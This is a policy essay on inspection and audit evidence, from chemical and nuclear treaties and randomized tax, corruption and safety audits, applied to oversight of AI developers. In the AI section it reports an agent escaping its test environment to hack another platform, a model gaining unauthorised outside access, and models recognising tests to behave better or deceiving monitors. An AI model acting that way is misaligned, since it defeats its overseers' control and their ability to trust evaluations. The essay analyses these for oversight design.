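The preparatory organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has practised on-site inspections in Kazakhstan and Jordan. In the 2014 exercise in Jordan, inspectors spent about five weeks looking for evidence of an invented nuclear test. Jordan wanted them to succeed, as the hosts of the OPCW's exercises did.

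From 1999 to 2024, North Korea was the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization's sensors detected all six of its tests without an inspection. Other nuclear powers held back even though nobody could legally demand an inspection of their test sites under the treaty. States can therefore comply with a ban even when the power to inspect them has no legal force, and it would be a mistake to credit that unused power with their restraint.

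### What statistical studies can measure

Some researchers have tried to separate the effect of a treaty from why states join it. A well-known dispute concerns an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain international payments. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that formally accepted the rule were more likely to follow it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the question with a model that also estimated why governments accepted the rule. Much of the apparent effect disappeared, because many of the governments that accepted the rule had been likely to comply anyway.

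In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) compared members and non-members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They adjusted for each state's willingness to make such commitments, which they estimated from its record of joining other treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members. But a state's general liking for treaties may not reflect how much it wants nuclear weapons. The treaty also combines inspections with a legal ban and access to civilian nuclear technology, so the result does not show how much of the effect comes from inspections.

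Studying inspections directly brings another selection problem. Inspectors often go where they already suspect violations, so a simple analysis may find more violations in heavily inspected states. Concluding that inspections cause violations would be like blaming doctors for illness because sick people see them more often.

Researchers have almost no variation to analyse for challenge inspections, because every member of the Convention has been subject to the same unused power since joining. Routine inspections are easier to study because most of the factories are selected by a weighted random draw. Researchers could compare the later declarations of inspected factories with those of similar factories that were not selected. They would learn whether inspections improve reporting, but not whether the possibility of a challenge inspection deters a secret weapons programme.

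### What regular use changed

The comparison most strongly supports the idea that regular use makes it less politically damaging to request an inspection. Quotas probably helped, because if each side has 18 inspections a year and uses them all, it can request the eighteenth without accusing the other side of anything.

The evidence that inspections build confidence is also fairly good. Inspections let members of the European treaties check one another's figures, and the end of New START inspections left the United States less sure of Russia's warhead numbers. But confidence depended on what inspectors could verify, and Iraq could not convince its enemies that it had destroyed its chemical weapons, even though it had.

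The effect of inspections on behaviour is the hardest to establish. Iraq's decision to give up weapons in 1991 is evidence that intrusive inspections can make a government do so. The cases of North Korea and Syria show that inspections can expose false declarations without preventing them. In Europe and under the missile treaties, most states kept their promises at times when they had other good reasons to.

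The causation may also run the other way. States may accept frequent inspections because they trust one another enough or have little to hide at the inspected sites. The most frequent inspections under these treaties took place at declared sites, while a challenge inspection under the Convention can take place anywhere. A few requests for challenge inspections would not necessarily make later ones routine.

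Regular inspections also make it clear when a government stops cooperating. When Russia stopped accepting inspections under the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and blocked their return under New START in 2022, other governments knew at once that something had changed. Under the Convention, a government may have decided years ago to refuse a challenge inspection, and nobody will find out until someone requests one.

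## What field experiments on audits show

A tax office can threaten some people with an audit, leave similar people alone, and compare what the two groups declare. It can also audit people without warning and see what they declare a year later. Such experiments, which no treaty allows, measure the effects of the threat and the audit separately.

Economists have run field experiments on audits with taxpayers, village officials and factories. Most use a lottery to decide who is threatened with an audit or receives one. In a large enough sample, those chosen and those not chosen are alike on average in everything else, including honesty. This avoids a problem in studies of treaties, where states inclined to obey a treaty are also more likely to join it.

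### Letters that threaten an audit

In January 1995 Minnesota's revenue commissioner wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to warn them that the department would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and might reopen earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996) compared them with about 3,400 similar taxpayers who got no letter. Both groups filed before anyone examined their returns, so any difference between them came from the threat and not from an audit.

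Among taxpayers with incomes up to $100,000, who make up 97% of the total, state tax rose by $87 more in the group that got the letter than in the control group, or about 6% of the average bill. The difference was $186 among people with business or farm income who paid estimated tax in instalments, and $36 among the rest. The sample overrepresented the first group, and after adjusting for this Coleman put the average at $41. Even if the letters had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The result was firmer for the balance owed at filing, which is less sensitive to swings in income and was $51 higher in the group that got the letter.

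Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically significant response among people who had no self-employment or farm income and paid no estimated tax. Most of these people probably had little to hide, because an employer had already reported their wages.

Taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Some declared more, but a statistical test that gives little weight to extreme cases showed that the group as a whole tended to declare less than the control group. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggested that these taxpayers saw an audit as a negotiation, which would give them a reason to open with a low figure. The evidence is thin because there were only 582 people in this income range, including the control group, and their incomes varied enormously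 from year to year.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. A St. Paul newspaper reported on the letters in February 1995, and other papers followed. Coleman thought the coverage would have made the threat more credible, but it could also have worried people in the control group, which would have hidden part of the effect. The department also sent 600 people a plain letter with its telephone numbers, to see whether any letter from the tax office would raise payments. It found no effect, but the group was too small to settle the question.

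Two further letters went to about 20,000 people each and did not threaten an audit. One explained what taxes pay for and made no clear difference. The other cited federal audits as evidence that most people file accurately, contrary to what many Minnesotans believed. It modestly raised reported income and tax, which is rare evidence that reassurance can itself improve compliance. Coleman cautions, however, that some recipients may have read even these letters as hinting at an audit.

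*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested both audits and the threat of audits in one experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a random half without warning and left the other half alone. In the second year, the researchers randomly divided people from both halves into three groups and told them in advance whether their chance of an audit was zero, 50% or 100%, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*.

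Both a past audit and a threatening letter led people to declare more of the income they report themselves, such as business profits. Neither had any effect on income that employers, banks and other third parties report to the tax office. The first-year audits help explain the difference, because they found that self-reported income made up only about 5% of total income but 87% of detected evasion. Detected evasion per krone was more than 100 times as high for self-reported income as for the rest.

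A Danish employee who leaves out part of her salary will almost certainly be caught, because the tax office can compare her return with her employer's report. An audit adds little to her chance of being caught. Auditors can miss cash work that leaves no records, so the true share of evasion that involves self-reported income may be higher than 87%.

The Convention has a modest counterpart to the employer's report, because exporting and importing states both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. But their figures disagree so often that comparing them is a much weaker check than the Danish one. Better trade figures might deter the diversion of imported chemicals more cheaply than extra inspections, but they would not help against a government that makes its own ingredients.

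### An audit announced in advance

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. Villagers elected a team to buy the materials and hire the workers, which gave the team's members a chance to steal.

The national audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken used a lottery among subdistricts to select 283 villages and told them, before work began, that the agency would certainly audit their road. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance of an audit.

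To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so his team built four short test roads to measure how much material disappears without theft.

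In the control villages, 27.7% of the money was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. If the audits had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 6 times in 100. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other smaller works, the gap was slightly larger and the evidence stronger. In one version of the analysis, which in effect drops some of the districts, the gap for the road alone shrinks to 4.8 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

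The agency had not yet audited most of the threatened villages when the engineers came. During construction, it had audited one village in each threatened subdistrict to show that the threat was real. Missing spending did not differ significantly between those villages and the ones still awaiting an audit, so Olken attributes the reduction to the threat rather than to the audits themselves.

However, officials within a subdistrict talk to one another, so most of the villages still waiting had probably heard about an audit nearby. The early audits may have made the threat believable to all the villages. Olken's experiment therefore supports the value of a threat that people know has been carried out nearby, but it does not show how villages would have responded to letters from an agency that had never audited anyone.

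Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly over procedures, such as missing receipts or tenders not put in writing. They rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. Embarrassment was a more likely penalty, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% went missing there. In the deterrence formula, the chance of an inspection was 100%, but the chances of detection and punishment still limited the effect.

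Some of the cheating may have changed form. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In villages threatened with an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay; the average for all households was 30%. Olken thinks nepotism was probably replacing theft, although relatives might also have been more reliable workers. Assad's government similarly kept its hidden weapons away from declared sites.

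An audit cost the project about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that an audit chance of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost, but the experiment did not test either rate.

He also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that these efforts reduced missing spending only where no audit was due. They argue that people watch officials less closely when they expect a professional to do it. If governments behave the same way, a trusted inspectorate could make them less watchful. That would be a drawback under the Convention, because only a government can request a challenge inspection.

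### What a visit adds to the threat

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from the Brazilian university IDP. Some municipalities were therefore audited more than once, and the researchers could compare them with those audited for the first time.

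Municipalities that had not been audited before still faced the risk of an audit, so the 8% is roughly the effect of a visit on top of that threat. The effect of the whole programme could be larger. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution, but they infer this from a model of how politicians behave, not from a separate experiment. The study measures corruption using the auditors' own reports, so a mayor who had learned to hide theft better would also look more honest.

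An audit can also weaken deterrence. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, staged audits in a laboratory and varied how much undeclared income the auditors detected. People complied more after an effective audit and less after an ineffective one. A laboratory game can't reproduce the stakes a government faces, but the finding is consistent with Tucker's fear that a bungled first challenge inspection would do harm.

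Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

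The same three researchers then studied 13,251 workplaces that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) entered in inspection lotteries between 2001 and 2010. The programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Chance alone would produce a difference of that size about 7 times in 100.

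OSHA inspected about 80% of the workplaces it had selected. It also inspected 24% of the unselected workplaces within the following three years, which made the comparison between the two groups less clear. At the workplaces inspectors reached, inspections reduced serious injuries by an estimated 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury avoided.

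These safety studies measure the benefit of fixing problems found on site as well as the deterrent value of inspections. An inspector who notices a missing machine guard can prevent an injury even if the employer never meant to break a rule. OPCW inspectors similarly help honest companies correct mistaken declarations, which an unused inspection power cannot do.

### When other firms hear about it

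In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases about serious violations to local newspapers and trade magazines. The fine had to be at least $40,000, according to the *Safety+Health* magazine article "Regulation by Shaming". A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how other workplaces reacted to the publicity.

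After a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. The number is so high partly because an inspection without publicity does little to change other employers' behaviour.

Employers seem to have feared how their own workers would respond to bad publicity. The American Economic Association notes in an article on the study that press releases may lose some of their effect as unions and local newspapers decline. Johnson's method is most informative about violations with fines near the cutoff, and publicising much worse or much milder ones could have a different effect.

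Each of these press releases described a violation that inspectors had already found. The study therefore supports regular inspections with published results more than holding a power in reserve. The OPCW can publish how many inspectors it has trained for a challenge inspection, but it has never conducted one, so it has no findings from one to publicize.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing a customer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the independent measurements showed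 that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

The researchers then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose half the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. They also had other technicians repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid the auditors more for accurate work. These auditors were 80% less likely than those auditing the other half to report a polluting plant as complying, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions.

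The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the new pay. But the factories responded even though the pollution limits stayed the same, so better information was enough to change what they did. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, describes how the researchers later promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

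The OPCW avoids the worst features of Gujarat's old system, because a host state neither chooses its inspectors nor pays them a fee. The OPCW also regularly tests its designated laboratories, which serves much the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Its weakness is that the governments it inspects also vote on its budget and can pay late. The Gujarat trial did not test that kind of dependence.

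### From taxpayers to governments

A government faces a different path from violation to punishment than the people in these experiments did.

| Step | Taxpayer in Minnesota | Village team in Indonesia | Government under the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an inspection | The tax office decides | The audit agency decides | Another government has to ask |
| Getting access | The office already holds the return | Auditors check the accounts and the road | The host can delay entry and shield parts of the site |
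| Finding the violation | Easy for wages, harder for business income | Mostly faulty paperwork, seldom proof of theft | Depends on good intelligence and on what the host has moved |
| Imposing a penalty | The state collects the unpaid tax and can add penalties | Public embarrassment, a lost election, rarely a prosecution | Member states have to vote for one |

The results apply best to the chemical companies that the OPCW routinely inspects. Like taxpayers, these companies report their own figures, and in a country such as Britain they can face prosecution for poor records. A warning that inspections will become more likely would probably make some of them more careful. With the consent of member states, the Secretariat could test this by sending the warning to a random half of the factories in its weighted draw and comparing the two halves' next declarations.

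Governments are harder to predict from these studies. A taxpayer can respond to a letter by declaring another $500, and a village team can steal a little less gravel. An average of thousands of such small changes is weak evidence of whether one government will give up a nerve-agent plant it considers essential to its survival. A government also has lawyers and diplomats, and under managed access it can bargain over what inspectors see. In that respect it resembles Minnesota's richest taxpayers, who seem to have responded to the threat of an audit by declaring less.

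The experiments also covered a few years at most, while the Convention's challenge power has gone unused for decades. Minnesota's tax office began examining the returns it had warned people about, and the Indonesian auditors came as promised, so neither experiment shows how quickly an empty threat loses its effect. To measure that, a tax office would have to warn the same people every year and never follow up, which few tax offices would want to admit to afterwards.

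The shift from theft to nepotism in Indonesia is more likely to apply to treaties, because it does not depend on courts or fines. Anyone who expects an inspection has a reason to move the violation to where inspectors do not look. This supports giving treaty inspectors the power to inspect undeclared sites, as long as governments believe that somebody will use it.

The experiment in Indonesian villages also shows that deterrence can work when prosecution is unlikely. Village leaders feared public embarrassment, and the threat of an audit had the most effect on those who soon faced election. Some governments also care about their reputation, but Assad's government, which had no election to fear, did not change its behavior after Syria lost its vote at the OPCW.

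## What this means for bodies that audit AI developers

AI companies fall somewhere between the taxpayers in those experiments and the governments bound by the Convention. They have lawyers, money and secrets to protect, but a government can fine them and order them to hand over documents. Some governments now rely on an AI audit body, either a public office or a private firm, to examine the companies, their models or the sites where their computers run.

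A developer's most closely guarded secret is usually a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The laws of California, New York and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

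### The powers that exist in December 2026

The European Union has the widest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can now request information, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

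The AI Office started by asking companies for information. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Requests to that many companies do not single anyone out, although these followed several hacking incidents that involved AI models.

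In October the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about the requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, they concerned two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a rival platform. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, so it sent the requests. Constantin (2026) also reported, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

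The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office go further and evaluate a model if a company's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The office must first consult a board of member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

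The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model, up to everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission sets the deadline and can order the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. OPCW inspectors have much weaker rights, since a host can watch them take every sample.

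If an evaluation goes badly for the company, the Commission can demand changes or start proceedings for a fine, in which the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before those proceedings begin. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

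The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. A large frontier developer is one that trains models above the 10²⁶ threshold and has annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follows it and has proper internal controls. The Act does not provide for an extra audit when somebody suspects a violation.

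Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

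According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow the same template but do not require an independent audit. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The authorities therefore depend largely on what developers tell them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers, much as the OPCW makes technical assistance visits only by invitation. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain has no dedicated AI law that could make the tests compulsory, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international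 agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first.

| Power | What starts it | Access | What can follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request | A decision by the AI Office | Documents and answers | A model evaluation, if the answers are insufficient | In use since August |
| EU model evaluation | Insufficient answers, or an investigation of systemic risk | Up to weights, source code and host computers | Corrective measures, a fine, withdrawal or recall | Available since August; the reported steps are information requests |
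| Illinois audit | The calendar, once a year | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A published report; a fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits begin in 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new model or a serious incident | What the developer publishes or reports | A civil penalty | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | A new model or a serious incident | What the developer publishes or reports | A civil penalty | In force since January 2026 |
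| UK AI Security Institute test | The developer's agreement | What the developer agrees to | Advice to the developer and the government | Voluntary |

The size of the penalties matters as much as access. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a safety test that its own plan requires. If Illinois catches it and imposes the maximum first fine of $1 million, the developer is still $4 million better off, so only bad publicity or the fear of later fines could deter it. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

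### What the treaty proposals would add

None of these laws lets one government send inspectors into another's territory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would allow such inspections. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods.

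The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Intelligence and police agencies would look for hidden chips using methods that include sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

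An agreement modeled on the Convention would let any member demand a challenge inspection and would require a large majority to stop it. Requiring a council to approve each inspection would be riskier under the proposed agreement than at the OPCW, because the agreement's council starts with two members, the United States and China. If both had to agree, each could block every inspection of its own sites.

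The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, deal with checking in more detail and leave the choice of rules to governments. Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 expert interviews. It describes six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

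- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of computing;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

None of the six layers is itself a challenge inspection, although inspectors carrying one out could interview staff or read the sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they fail if the people involved are loyal or lie well. The technical layers would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade them until researchers solve several open problems.

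Nuclear treaties also offer a lesson for bodies that audit AI developers. A state that is breaking the rules may refuse to cooperate, so inspectors never see the violation itself. Governments can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, or write the agreement so that refusing is itself a violation. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 suggests that such a rule makes it easier to accuse a state but does not get inspectors in.

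Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four proposed principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The British announcement does not describe an inspection procedure or specify whether the experts could visit sites without an invitation. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

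### Matching the parts

Much of the chemical system has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Chemical weapons | AI |
|---|---|
| Declared plant | Declared data centre |
| Undeclared site | Hidden data centre or scattered collection of chips |
| Schedules and tonnage thresholds | Limits on training operations and on numbers of chips |
| Mass balance | Accounting for the use of every chip |
| Sampling | Running tests on a model |
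| Managed access | Rules that protect weights, code and data during an audit |
| Designated laboratories | Independent experts who evaluate models |

Baker and colleagues make the same split between declared and undeclared activity. Verifiers would check that declarations about the use of AI chips are true and that the declared uses follow the rules. They would separately check that nobody is using known data centres for undeclared work or hiding other data centres. Routine visits suit the checks on declared use, but for hidden data centres verifiers need intelligence and a right to inspect sites without an invitation.

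Accounting for chips works much like the ink factory's mass balance:

available chip-hours = declared training + declared use by customers + idle time and repairs + unexplained use

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and the operator can account for 20 million. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rough figure for an H100, the missing 1.6 million chip-hours could have supplied 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. An error of just over 3% in the chip-hour count could hide a run at the limit, so power meters and logs would have to be more accurate than that.

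Managed access is harder to apply to AI audits. An OPCW inspector who sees a secret radar part cannot take it away, and a photograph of it would not work as a radar, but a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. A developer therefore has good reason to fear an auditor who can copy the weights, even an honest one, because somebody else might steal them from the auditor.

Illinois lets the developer keep its papers on the premises and limit what the auditor takes away. The EU rules let the Commission demand the model's weights, but the experts it appoints must follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. A middle course is for evaluators to run their own tests on the developer's computers and take away only the results, much like on-site chemical analysis. As with the OPCW's blinding software, the evaluators would have to make sure that the developer cannot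 use the confidentiality protections to hide a violation.

### Inspecting a secret training run

Suppose the proposed agreement is in force and uses the Convention's deadlines for undeclared sites. One government suspects another of training a forbidden model on 4,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse. The chips would have cost about $125 million at the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give.

At the same rough figure for each chip, the warehouse performs 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day and passes the limit of 10²⁴ in just over a week. The host gets 12 hours' notice of the location and can keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they land, a total of up to five days. In that time the chips can perform another 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run that had reached a third of the limit when the notice came could cross it before the inspectors got inside.

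The host would probably use the time before inspectors gain access to remove evidence. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The host could send it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 27 minutes, or an engineer could copy it to a portable drive and take it home in their car, which inspectors could not search under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

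Moving the 4,000 chips takes more work, but the host could finish before it has to record departing vehicles. Suppose the chips sit in 500 servers that weigh 130 kilograms each, or 65 tonnes in all. Ten crews, each removing one server every 15 minutes, could empty the building in 12.5 hours. The host does not have to start recording vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land, which is at least 24 hours after it learns the location.

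| Evidence | Time to remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Minutes | Copies elsewhere |
| Logs and code | Minutes to delete, longer to falsify well | Backups, messages between staff |
| Chips | Less than a day | Sales and delivery records, satellite pictures of lorries |
| Power and cooling equipment | Days or weeks | Bills and meter records at the electricity company |
| Staff | Hours to send them home | What they know |

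An AI developer could move its chips to another warehouse and be training on them again the following week. A nerve-agent plant is much harder to clear out, because its owners may not be able to move the reactors without contaminating the lorries that carry them.

The Convention's timetable would therefore have to change for AI audits. Monitoring of the exits would have to start when the host gets the notice and cover the data connections as well as the gates. The requesting government could have satellites watching the warehouse before it sends its request. The agreement could also make it a violation to delete logs after notice, so that an empty disk would be evidence. These measures would not stop a determined host from copying the model weights, because copying them takes less time than inspectors need to fly in from The Hague.

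The proposed limit of 16 H100s would help inspectors because it applies to owning the hardware, whatever it is used for. Inspectors who found 4,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse would not have to prove that anybody had trained a model on them. The limit is strict enough for this purpose, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Large training runs are also difficult to hide. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, a developer would need about 96,000 of these chips, which would draw about 125 megawatts if each uses 1.3 kilowatts with its server. An electricity company would notice, and an intelligence agency might too. The inspection is most likely to fail against a small, efficient project, and such projects become more dangerous as developers learn to train better models with less computing.

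Even an inspection that finds an empty building may do some good. A host that moves its hardware out beforehand loses days of training, risks being seen on the road, and reveals that it has something to hide to dozens of drivers and technicians, any of whom could later talk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is legal. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection requires one state to accuse another, and a state can't easily promise in advance that it will. The AI Office can open an evaluation itself and fine a company that refuses access, so the chance of an evaluation depends on that office's priorities rather than on a government's willingness to accuse another.

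An office that can start an inspection on its own initiative has a considerable advantage, but the IAEA has the same power and has rarely used it. An office can also hesitate for political reasons. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, and European officials have to consider how Washington would react to a recall of an American model.

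National law also has gaps that a treaty would have to fill. It works on companies that want to sell in the country or have staff and property there, but it is of little use against a government that secretly trains a model for its own army. The Illinois law even excludes risks that arise from lawful activity of the federal government.

The OPCW inspects only about 4% of the factories it covers each year, but the AI Office has far fewer companies to check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If 36 people each work 200 days a year and spend half of that time on evaluations, they have 120 person-days for each of 30 companies, compared with an average of 11 inspector-days for an OPCW industry inspection. The unit could therefore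 examine every company every year, although testing a frontier model takes far more effort than inspecting a factory.

Software leaves no chemical residue, so compliance is hard for inspectors to verify and for honest developers to prove. OPCW inspectors who watch a furnace burn a tonne of mustard gas know that this tonne is gone, but a regulator who orders a company to destroy a dangerous model and watches an engineer delete the weights cannot know whether other copies exist. Even a company that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it, as Iraq was after it destroyed chemical weapons in 1991 without inspectors present.

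Testing an AI model also has no good parallel in chemical inspections. Sampling a drum of sarin does not change its contents, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Illinois law requires developers to report one form of this behaviour as a serious incident, namely when a model deceives them to get round their monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

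The formula for how much an empty search should reassure an inspector also applies to AI evaluations. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would help with a serious cyberattack, and the test catches 80% of models that would. After a clean result, the evaluator should still put the chance at about 8%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 40%, and the evaluator should put the chance at about 20%.

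Switching off the company's logging keeps it from learning what the evaluators asked and training the model to pass, but the model still sees the test because it has to read the questions. Access to the weights may help more, because evaluators can then study the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but the methods for doing this are immature. The AI Security Institute told the British government in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors might still reach the wrong conclusion even if a developer gave them all the access they asked for.

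### The case for regular use

An AI audit body that evaluates every large developer each year can visit one without accusing it of anything. Inspections in Europe and under New START became ordinary in this way. The first EU information requests had the same advantage because they went to so many companies.

Regular visits also give auditors practice, as routine work does for OPCW inspectors. Without that practice, the AI Office might carry out its first full evaluation during a crisis, while the company's lawyers raise objections and newspapers ask for results. If a company refused a visit, auditors would also find out while there was still time to respond.

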